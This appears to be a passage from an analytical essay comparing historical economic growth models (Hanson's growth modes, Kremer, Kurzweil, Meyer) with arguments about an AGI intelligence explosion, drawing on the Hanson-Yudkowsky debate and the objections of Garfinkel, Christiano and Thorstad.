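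### Whether "ideas" and "workers" are too broad

In this account, "ideas" include crop rotation, the steam engine and the transistor, and "workers" include a medieval peasant and a program running in a data centre. With categories this wide, almost any two periods of growth could count as the same process, and they might be alike only in how they are described.

The best defence of this account is that it can be tested. It implies that acceleration should stop when extra output no longer leads to more labour, and growth did stop accelerating after birth rates fell. It also implies that AI would not restart the loop if it only helped people do their jobs, while people remained essential and their number didn't depend on output. Neither prediction follows from merely labelling all progress "ideas". But the fall in birth rates is a single episode, and the economists who built these models already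 knew about it.

Garfinkel proposed a thought experiment that further tests the use of the word "ideas". In it, the world of 10,000 BCE has the same tools and way of life, but as many people as in 2020 and an Earth large enough to hold them. If early ideas are easier to find than later ones, Kremer's theory implies that these foragers would soon innovate and grow much faster than the modern world does. In Jones's equation, the two worlds have the same p, but the foragers have a much smaller A. With φ at 0.5 and modern technology at 100 times the foragers' level, their technology would grow at ten times our percentage rate.

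Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. Still, it is hard to believe that billions of foragers without writing, cities or schools would outpace modern laboratories. The example suggests that the number of minds matters much less without institutions that let people specialise, keep records and learn from strangers. Garfinkel also asks whether a model can really treat changes in culture, institutions and energy sources as minor disturbances.

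Roodman replied that economists normally use "technology" to mean everything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, including institutions and culture. A larger population may improve these too. It can form more societies, which try different arrangements, often by accident, and others can copy what works. Inventions such as the printing press can also prompt changes in institutions.

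This reply answers the charge that Kremer's model ignores institutions, but it makes the charge of vagueness harder to answer. If "technology" means whatever raises output from given inputs, then better technology raised output by definition. The substantive claim is that a larger population improves technology, in this broad sense, in a predictable way. Garfinkel doubts this, at least for institutions and culture, because he thinks deeper structural forces shape them more than a gradual accumulation of ideas does.

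The disagreement matters for AI because AGI could, as in the thought experiment, add an enormous number of minds in a short time while laws, firms and customs stayed much as they were. These minds would be far better placed than the foragers because they would have modern science and working laboratories from the start. But if institutions change at their own pace, the extra minds would speed up invention more than they sped up the rest of what economists call technology, and growth would increasingly depend on the slower parts.

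## The view that causes change while one pattern persists

Under the one-pattern view, a forecaster who finds the ideas loop too vague can give up on a single mechanism and still expect growth to accelerate again. Some supporters see history as a few long eras of steady growth, each with a far faster growth rate than the one before. Others see a long series of breakthroughs arriving at ever shorter intervals.

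### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known division into eras comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). A growth mode is a long period with its own typical growth rate. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether another, faster mode could follow the present one.

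In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson fit two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. For the time before 10,000 BCE, he used only two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

The first model adds several exponentials together:

output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

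Each term stands for a part of the economy that grows at a constant rate. D is its doubling time, c is its size at the starting date, and t is the number of years since then. A fast-growing part makes no visible difference while it is small, but it eventually outgrows the others and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson's best fit has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and an average error of 1.8%. The 230,000-year, 860-year and 15-year terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history, and Hanson suspects the model needs it only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

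The second model lets each transition be sharp or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The overall growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, with the new mode weighted by y^a / (x^a + y^a). Hanson's fit gives a = 2.4 for farming and a = 0.094 for industry. With those values, farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is fewer than three doublings of the farming mode. Industry's takes about 430 years, or 67 doublings of the industrial mode.

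Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
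| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | about 65,000-fold |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140 times | over 590-fold so far |

The first row covers the largest brain size among animals, which Hanson estimates from fossils. He admits this isn't economic output but treats it as the growth that mattered before there were people.

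Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while the flexible model, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold. Since 2000 the flexible model has predicted too much growth. It puts the world halfway through a transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years, which implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The comparison is rough because De Long and Roodman value output differently, but the acceleration the model predicted hasn't happened.

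### From past jumps to the next mode

Hanson forecasts a new mode by assuming that the next jump in speed will resemble earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson mentions a doubling time in days, but adds that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

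The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range of possible next doubling times, from about three weeks to four years, because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data give little reason to prefer the more startling forecast.

To estimate when the next growth mode will arrive, Hanson assumes that industry will multiply output about as much as earlier modes did. On that assumption, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, so it is late. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

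A new mode of this kind would bring a fast takeoff, unlike smooth hyperbolic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years later, output might have grown a million-fold. Growth would rise too quickly to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

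Hanson's forecasts have varied. In the June 1998 email *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson forecast a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps to begin within 50 years. In the 2008 essay, the range was a week to a month. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson expects a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which output may double every few months or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that Hanson is still extrapolating from the old table of modes.

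### Why growth might come in steps

If faster growth was possible all along, something must explain why the economy did not grow faster earlier. Hanson's simplest explanation is a minimum scale: a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant, people discover new modes by chance and make more attempts in a larger economy. Either way, a transition should occur roughly when output reaches some threshold.

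The new mode might also exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. Hanson therefore looked for a part of the eighteenth-century economy that was already growing at an industrial pace, and found scientific publishing. The number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Perhaps the industrial mode began when networks of specialists started to spread knowledge through writing, whereas farming had spread through the movement of seeds and tools. Hanson considers the evidence for this weak, and acknowledges in the 2008 essay that nobody knows precisely how or why the industrial revolution arose.

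The pattern alone doesn't identify the next mode, so Hanson needs a separate argument for AI. In rich countries, farming, energy, transport and construction each account for only a small part of the economy, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them would barely change the total. Human labour earns about two-thirds of all income. A cheap substitute for it would affect nearly everything. Hanson gives three reasons to expect growth to speed up as a result:

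- Factories can build machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones.
- The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows.
- Heavier use of computers leads to further improvements in them.

Machines that matched people would be enough for all of this, even if AI never redesigned itself. In 2008, Hanson thought the most promising way to build them was to copy human brains into software.

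Hanson had earlier doubted that any single technology could do so much. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published four days before the email of June 1998, describes a slow mode of growth, limited by people's unwillingness to wait for returns on their savings, and a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth. To push the economy into the fast mode, a technology would have to raise the return on even the worst investment people make, because whatever it failed to improve would hold back the rest. Hanson expected the economy to reach the fast mode in about a century and a half, through the accumulation of all new technologies. The case for AI in the later essay can be read as a reply to this doubt, since almost every investment needs human labour.

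But this argument for AI doesn't clearly produce a jump as large as the pattern requires. A reader's comment under Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* quotes the result of his separate economic model of machine intelligence, in which the economy grows 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months. That is about ten times as fast as ordinary growth, but some forty times slower than a doubling every two weeks. Hanson thought shorter doubling times were possible, but the claim that output would double in weeks comes mainly from the size of past jumps.

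More recently, Hanson's *AI is Acceleration* comes close to the one-cause view. It argues that most of the issues people have with AI are issues with the future in general, which AI might bring sooner. Over the past thousand years, people have become much better at increasing wealth but hardly any faster at increasing their numbers. AI systems could multiply very quickly, which would end this imbalance.

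### Kurzweil and the spacing of milestones

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed a broader pattern, the law of accelerating returns, in a 1999 book and a 2001 essay. According to this law, each stage of evolution or technology produces better methods, which make the next stage arrive sooner. Kurzweil's main example is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Five successive technologies sustained its growth through the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, by which time engineers were working on a replacement.

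Computing shows how different causes can produce one continuous curve without a coincidence. Vacuum tubes and transistors work on different physical principles, but the same customers wanted faster calculation, and manufacturers switched only when the new device promised to be better. The world economy has no equivalent customer, since nobody in 1700 was looking for a replacement for farming in order to keep growth on its earlier curve.

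Kurzweil extended the law to the whole history of life. A chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* plots major events, such as the first cells, the first mammals and the invention of writing, by how long ago each occurred and how soon the next one followed. The points fall near a straight line on logarithmic scales. Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to suit the theory by using fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

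Much of this material came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, who assembled thirteen such lists for a 2002 paper and grouped their entries into 28 milestones. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone added multiplied by the time until the next one. Together, these choices automatically make a shorter gap mean a larger jump in complexity, so the chart can't provide independent evidence that complexity rose faster.

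The physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of about twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the spread of computers. Each interval was about 2.7 times shorter than the previous one. If that continued, infinitely many turning points would occur before a finite date, which for Panov's list was around 2004. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, reanalysed Panov's list and the one that Kurzweil used. Hyperbolas fitted both almost perfectly, with end dates of 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the other. Korotayev interpreted these dates as the point when the acceleration would give way to a slowdown.

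Both lists follow a much older example. Roodman traces the idea to François Meyer, who proposed a law of accelerating evolution in 1947. Meyer's evidence from human history was four upswings, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about two-fifths as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the next upswing would have come around 2010, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2185. Meyer explained the pattern by appealing to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman calls pseudoscientific.

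The almost perfect fits are less impressive than they look, because the compilers chose which events to include. The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early events on Kurzweil's chart were arbitrary choices. People also remember the recent past in more detail. If a historian picks one major event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. That looks like a perfect acceleration, but it results entirely from how the historian chose the events. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that a chart which counts years back from the present will seem to converge on the present no matter when someone draws it. Meyer's dates converge more than two centuries after he wrote, so this bias may not explain every list, but four dates are too few to be sure.

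Using many lists removes the effect of one compiler's arbitrary choices, but not a bias that all the compilers share. Modis himself rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. He argued that natural growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first, and his own fit implied that the rate of change had already peaked.

World output is a better measure in this respect, because nobody has to decide which events matter. But Roodman notes that several studies that fit hyperbolas to it, including earlier work by Korotayev, describe their methods imprecisely and evidently give no margins of error.

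### Later modes hidden in earlier ones

Roodman also objects that Hanson's equation, taken literally, implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but were still too small to notice. In the sum of exponentials, the term that doubles every 15 years became the largest in 1903. If it had always doubled at that rate, it would have been worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a cent in Roman times. Two million years ago it would have been smaller by about another forty thousand powers of ten, which is too small to correspond to any real economic activity.

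A supporter can reply that each mode began at some later date and that the equation describes only what happened afterwards. The minimum-scale explanation supports this reading. But on this reading the equation leaves out the most important step, the start of a new mode, so it can't be used by itself to predict when another will begin.

Roodman also points out that a long enough chain of faster modes leads to a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential. Suppose every mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before. The industrial mode would last 50 years, the next one four months, and the one after that less than a day. All later modes together would take under ten minutes.

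Hanson's steps climb much like a hyperbola. In the flexible model, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, and 7.6 times under farming before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. Those ratios correspond to a scale exponent B of about 0.9. Hanson considers an infinite series of modes unreasonable and argues mainly for one more, though in 2023 he thought another could plausibly follow within a year or two. It is sensible to stop there, but the pattern gives no reason to expect the series to end after one more mode rather than before it.

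### How much a few jumps can support

Only two of Hanson's jumps, those to farming and industry, are economic. If, as he assumes, each jump is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the logarithms of the jumps follow a bell curve, these two give a 95% prediction range for the next doubling time of under an hour to 12 years. Adding the jump from brain growth to hunting narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks, so most of the forecast's apparent precision depends on data about prehistoric animal brains.

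Even that range assumes that Hanson has divided history correctly. The industrial revolution was a 140-fold speed-up in the flexible model but a 60-fold one in the 2008 essay, which uses today's doubling time of 15 years. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) starts from the same three eras and rounds their growth rates to under a hundredth of a percent, a fraction of a percent, and single digits. It concludes that a fourth age would have double-digit growth and a doubling time measured in years. Panov's turning points suggest a still smaller speed-up of about 2.7 times, if their spacing is a fair guide to the pace of change, and it would take five such steps to equal one of Hanson's jumps.

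Hanson has looked for evidence that his eras are real. Many archaeologists once believed that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, which might have counted as an extra revolution. *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. Hanson cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but a continuous acceleration with no separate modes would also explain them.

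A change of mode also doesn't have to be part of a series. Garfinkel finds it plausible in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the industrial revolution was a phase transition, a change in what drives growth, but does not conclude that another is due.

### Whether a pattern answers the coincidence argument

Martin's puzzle was why AGI should start driving growth along the old curve just as the previous cause stopped doing so. If one cause has replaced another twice before, with similar results, a third replacement is less surprising. But the earlier replacements also need an explanation, because without one there are several coincidences instead of one.

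People can reasonably trust a regularity they can't explain. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides, because they had seen thousands of tides. A pattern based on two economic jumps, whose sizes depend on the choice of model, deserves far less trust.

The minimum-scale explanation gives a reason for the timing of new modes but doesn't explain why each should be a hundred or more times as fast as the last. If a new mode becomes possible only in a large enough economy, earlier growth helps bring it about, and AI depends on the wealth that earlier growth produced. But a threshold could just as well lead to a mode that was three times as fast.

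Kurzweil's law does offer a reason for the acceleration, which is that better tools help people make the next tools sooner. But the same mechanism then operates in every era, which makes the one-pattern view a version of the one-cause view. "Tools" is also then at least as broad a category as "ideas", especially if it has to include the methods by which cells evolved.

A weaker pattern can persist without a shared mechanism. A new mode of growth can come to dominate the economy only if it is faster than the old one, and slower newcomers stay too small to show up in the record. Any list of successive dominant modes will therefore show growth speeding up, even if their causes are unrelated. This explains why the jumps all go in the same direction, but not their size, and it doesn't guarantee that a faster mode remains to be found.

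## The view that AGI takeoff has a cause of its own

If successive booms can have unrelated causes, an AGI takeoff may have a cause unrelated to whatever sped up growth before it. Supporters of this view can point out that the best-known argument for a takeoff doesn't use economic history, and that many economic historians doubt the earlier acceleration had a single cause.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard (Good 1962). Its builders could probably make one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in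 science" at that stage.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) turned this idea into a short argument. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

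This argument doesn't refer to world output, population or any past rate of growth. It would be just as strong in a world whose economy had grown at a constant rate for ten thousand years, if someone there could build the first machine. It also includes no date. Good made a separate forecast, quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on that forecast.

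How far self-improvement can go depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose that every gain in ability leads to a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If k is 0.9, the total never passes 100. The gains add up without limit only if k is at least 1.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. It reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

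Fermi knew when to stop because he understood the physics of the atoms. Someone who only extended the graph of past neutron levels would have had no warning. People who think AGI takeoff has a separate cause believe that extending the graph of world output would likewise give no warning of it. Yudkowsky doesn't argue from this comparison that AI must behave like uranium.

### Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion

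Yudkowsky distinguished Good's argument from the long-run acceleration of technology, two ideas that people often treat as one, in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He described three "logically distinct" schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, which show when AI will arrive |
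| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future deeply strange | Nobody can predict anything about the world after they appear |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | The feedback runs away and soon produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones |

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who uses Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to predict the year 2099 assumes that chips will improve on the same schedule even after minds far faster than human engineers begin to design them. If those minds speed up the work, progress will outpace Moore's law, and Martin's puzzle doesn't arise.

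The essay also claims that intelligence has always been the source of technology, which sounds closer to the one-cause view. But Davidson and Yudkowsky have different feedback loops in mind. For thousands of years, people used their brains to improve tools and farms, and the extra output supported more brains, but no invention produced a much better brain. Davidson thinks AI could restore this loop, which broke in about 1880. Yudkowsky thinks AI would create a new loop, in which inventions greatly improve the intelligence that makes them.

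Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued unchanged past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest, off the cuff, that chips might get harder to improve as fast as the machines got better at improving them. This is Martin's coincidence on a smaller scale, because the difficulty of improving chips and the ability of the minds designing them would have to rise in step for no apparent reason.

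Yudkowsky offers an equally naive extrapolation in the other direction, though he doesn't believe its numbers. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers in 18 months and then run on those computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. If the engineers benefit from every small improvement immediately, the growth rate of computer speed is proportional to the speed. This is the hyperbolic formula with B equal to 1, as in Kremer's model. The two mechanisms have almost nothing in common, however, and the constant s would differ enormously.

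### Whether past revolutions are the right comparison

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. Tools improve one another throughout the economy, but in Hanson's view these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He thought no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

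Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later. It never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that improving tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better.

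Yudkowsky answered that AI should be compared with larger events than farming, which "sets too low a standard." He argued that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped people edit documents, but those people still thought with the same brains. This makes Engelbart's failure weak evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that AI would succeed.

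The dispute was partly about how to forecast anything new. Hanson favoured an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. For example, people who plan their Christmas shopping in detail finish later than they expect, and would make a better forecast by asking when they finished last year. Hanson also thought theories about unfamiliar things should first prove useful on familiar ones, because new theories are easy to invent.

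In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), a post in the debate, Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend across a change in whatever produces it. It seemed reasonable to him to extend Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, since human engineers would still be doing the work, but not past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster than humans. He later compared this objection to a 1976 criticism by the economist Robert Lucas. Unemployment had tended to fall when inflation rose, but only while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted.

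An outside view also requires choosing similar cases. Kurzweil compared AI to earlier computing, Hanson to farming and industry, and one online commenter to past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which had proved false. Each choice gives a different forecast. Yudkowsky argued that the method works less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other.

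Yudkowsky had written that once minds could redesign themselves, the graph of progress would look "completely different from Earth's history so far". Hanson's reply, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), treated this as a general theory in which growth rates depend mostly on how deep a level each innovation reaches. According to a later summary of the post, Hanson thought that history could test the theory and that its predictions seemed false.

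Both Hanson and Yudkowsky were less certain than their debate might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprising it would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky admitted that he could use his approach to predict that "things should speed up here", but not by how much. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect progress to exceed the old trend, but not a timetable for a takeoff.

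Hanson expected growth to come from huge numbers of copied human minds, while Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter much more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. On Hanson's view, AI mostly adds more workers, as population growth once did. Yudkowsky's view, if right, would support the idea that takeoff has a cause of its own, because AI would add something that no earlier boom had. Hanson replied to a draft of the 2013 paper that leaving improvements in speed, size and design out of a model did not mean they were negligible.

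### The Industrial Revolution as a phase transition

Garfinkel makes the historical half of the case in the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He compares two accounts of growth. In one, the same dynamics sped up growth from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In the other, which he finds somewhat more appealing, the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition in which a barrier fell or a new feedback began. He considers the population data too poor to decide between them, so he relies on other evidence.

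The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, a small part of the world that produced far more than its share of the key inventions. China was similarly advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people, but it made little technological progress in the same period. If the number of minds was what mattered, growth would have been unlikely to take off in Britain.

Countries also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and most of the gap is due to political institutions. Before industrialisation, similar barriers might have held back every country. Growth would then have jumped when the first country overcame them, even if its population had hardly changed.

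Earlier growth also seems to have had different sources. Between about 200 and 1800 CE, China grew largely by planting new crops, turning marshes and hillsides into fields, and expanding its markets. Better machines contributed much less. Nearly all its energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could drive a mill beside it but couldn't send power elsewhere. Fossil fuels removed these limits, and organised science began to supply new techniques steadily.

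Coal alone can't explain the change, since it mattered little before the nineteenth century and growth was already rising by then. Garfinkel points to the economic historian Robert Allen, who links several causes. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so it was worth inventing machines that saved labour, and cheap coal made those machines economical to run. Trade and manufacturing also spread literacy and numeracy. Together these conditions made sustained research profitable, perhaps for the first time.

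Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely. If seven factors each make growth 1.5 times as fast and all of them change within a century, growth becomes about 17 times as fast in a single jump. If they change at random times over two thousand years, growth becomes 1.5 times as fast every three centuries or so, which looks much like continuous acceleration. Anyone who lists seven factors and still expects a jump must explain what made them change together.

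Garfinkel answered that people can believe the factors changed together without knowing why, and that historians generally think they did. Historians such as Allen also describe causal links between the factors, though Garfinkel admits that something about the timing remains mysterious. Christiano accepted that the changes might have coincided, but not that listing them gave any further reason to expect a jump. He seems right, because the reason to expect a jump comes from causal links like Allen's, and a longer list of factors without such links would weaken the case.

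Christiano also gave less weight to Britain's lead. He argued that a delay of a few centuries is a small fluctuation over ten thousand years, and that China might have industrialised soon enough by itself. Garfinkel replied that economic historians almost all think China was not on that path. By one estimate, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano still thought it reasonably likely that China would have been innovating rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years.

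Even if Garfinkel is right, a boom from AGI isn't unlikely. A new cause has already made economic growth jump once, and another could do so again.

### AGI as one more invention

A takeoff can have its own cause and still depend on earlier growth. Ordinary growth would produce AGI, which would then drive further growth through a new mechanism.

Allen's account of Britain has the same structure. Growth based on trade could not have lasted, but it created the high wages that made machines profitable. It thus helped bring about growth based on invention but did not determine how fast that growth was.

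Whether AGI would add a new driver depends on what kind of invention it is. Anton Howes, an economic historian, pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's work that each invention raises output by a finite amount. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. Growth continues only because new inventions keep arriving. If AGI were like the tractor but raised output fourfold over twenty years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth during that time. Growth would then return to its old rate unless AGI also made later inventions arrive faster.

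Christiano gives rough numbers for how a new driver of growth might first appear. An automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. He still thinks a fast takeoff, as he defines it, is unlikely, partly because the automated part would need the rest of the economy.

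### Thorstad's objection

All of this assumes that AI could keep improving itself quickly enough to matter, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but not that self-improvement would then quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim of such rapid and sustained growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Supporters of the separate-causes view would find this demand especially hard to meet, because they can't cite past economic growth as a precedent for the same process.

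Thorstad's central reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change this, because the difficulty comes from the research problems themselves.

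He uses this to attack an argument by Bostrom, who wrote that

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort / difficulty

If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, which he treats as progress made under constant effort. But Thorstad points out that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

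This undermines Bostrom's evidence, but rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out an explosion. If effort grows as I^e and difficulty as I^a, where I is intelligence, then the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to I^(e − a − 1), so the exponent B is e − a − 1. If smarter systems also run faster and in larger numbers, e could be well above 1. With e at 2 and a at 0.5, for example, ideas get harder to find but B is still 0.5. Kremer's model likewise allows growth to accelerate while research gets harder. An explosion requires e to be greater than a + 1, and only measurements of AI research can settle whether it is.

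Yudkowsky had addressed diminishing returns more than a decade earlier. He argued that brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*. He concedes that this is hard to quantify. It is also evidence about natural selection, and engineers may face a different kind of difficulty.

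Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole runs only ten times as fast. New chip factories take years to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky replies that a capable AI would look for ways around such obstacles, starting with better software for the computers it already has. He adds that physics allows much faster computation than the brain's, since signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Neither point guarantees a way around every bottleneck, but even a tenfold limit would allow a decade of research in a year.

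Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Yudkowsky's chess figures complicate this. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Most of that gain must have come from better software. Whether gains are linear also depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad could fairly reply that defenders of an explosion still have to say which scale matters.

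Thorstad's conclusion does not cover every possible takeoff. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, and he leaves weaker economic claims unchallenged, as worth serious consideration. A supporter of separate causes could therefore fall back on a smaller leap, in which AI systems roughly match people but become very numerous. But a takeoff looks more like the old ideas loop as it depends less on minds far better than ours.

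## Does the historical record show one trend?

Each of the three views is a proposed explanation of why growth accelerated for thousands of years. But if growth stayed slow and irregular until about 1800 and then jumped, there was no long acceleration before that date for a shared cause to explain. Everyone in the debate agrees that the world economy grew much faster in 1900 than in 1700. They disagree about the ten thousand years before that, for which most of the figures are guesses.

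### Where the numbers come from

The usual population figures for the time before farming come from Edward Deevey's 1960 article in *Scientific American*. He put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. According to Roodman, the figure of 1 million is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Newer estimates aren't clearly better. Hanson assumed half a million people around 750,000 BCE, a figure from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but the density and area stated in that paper multiply to 9.65 million.

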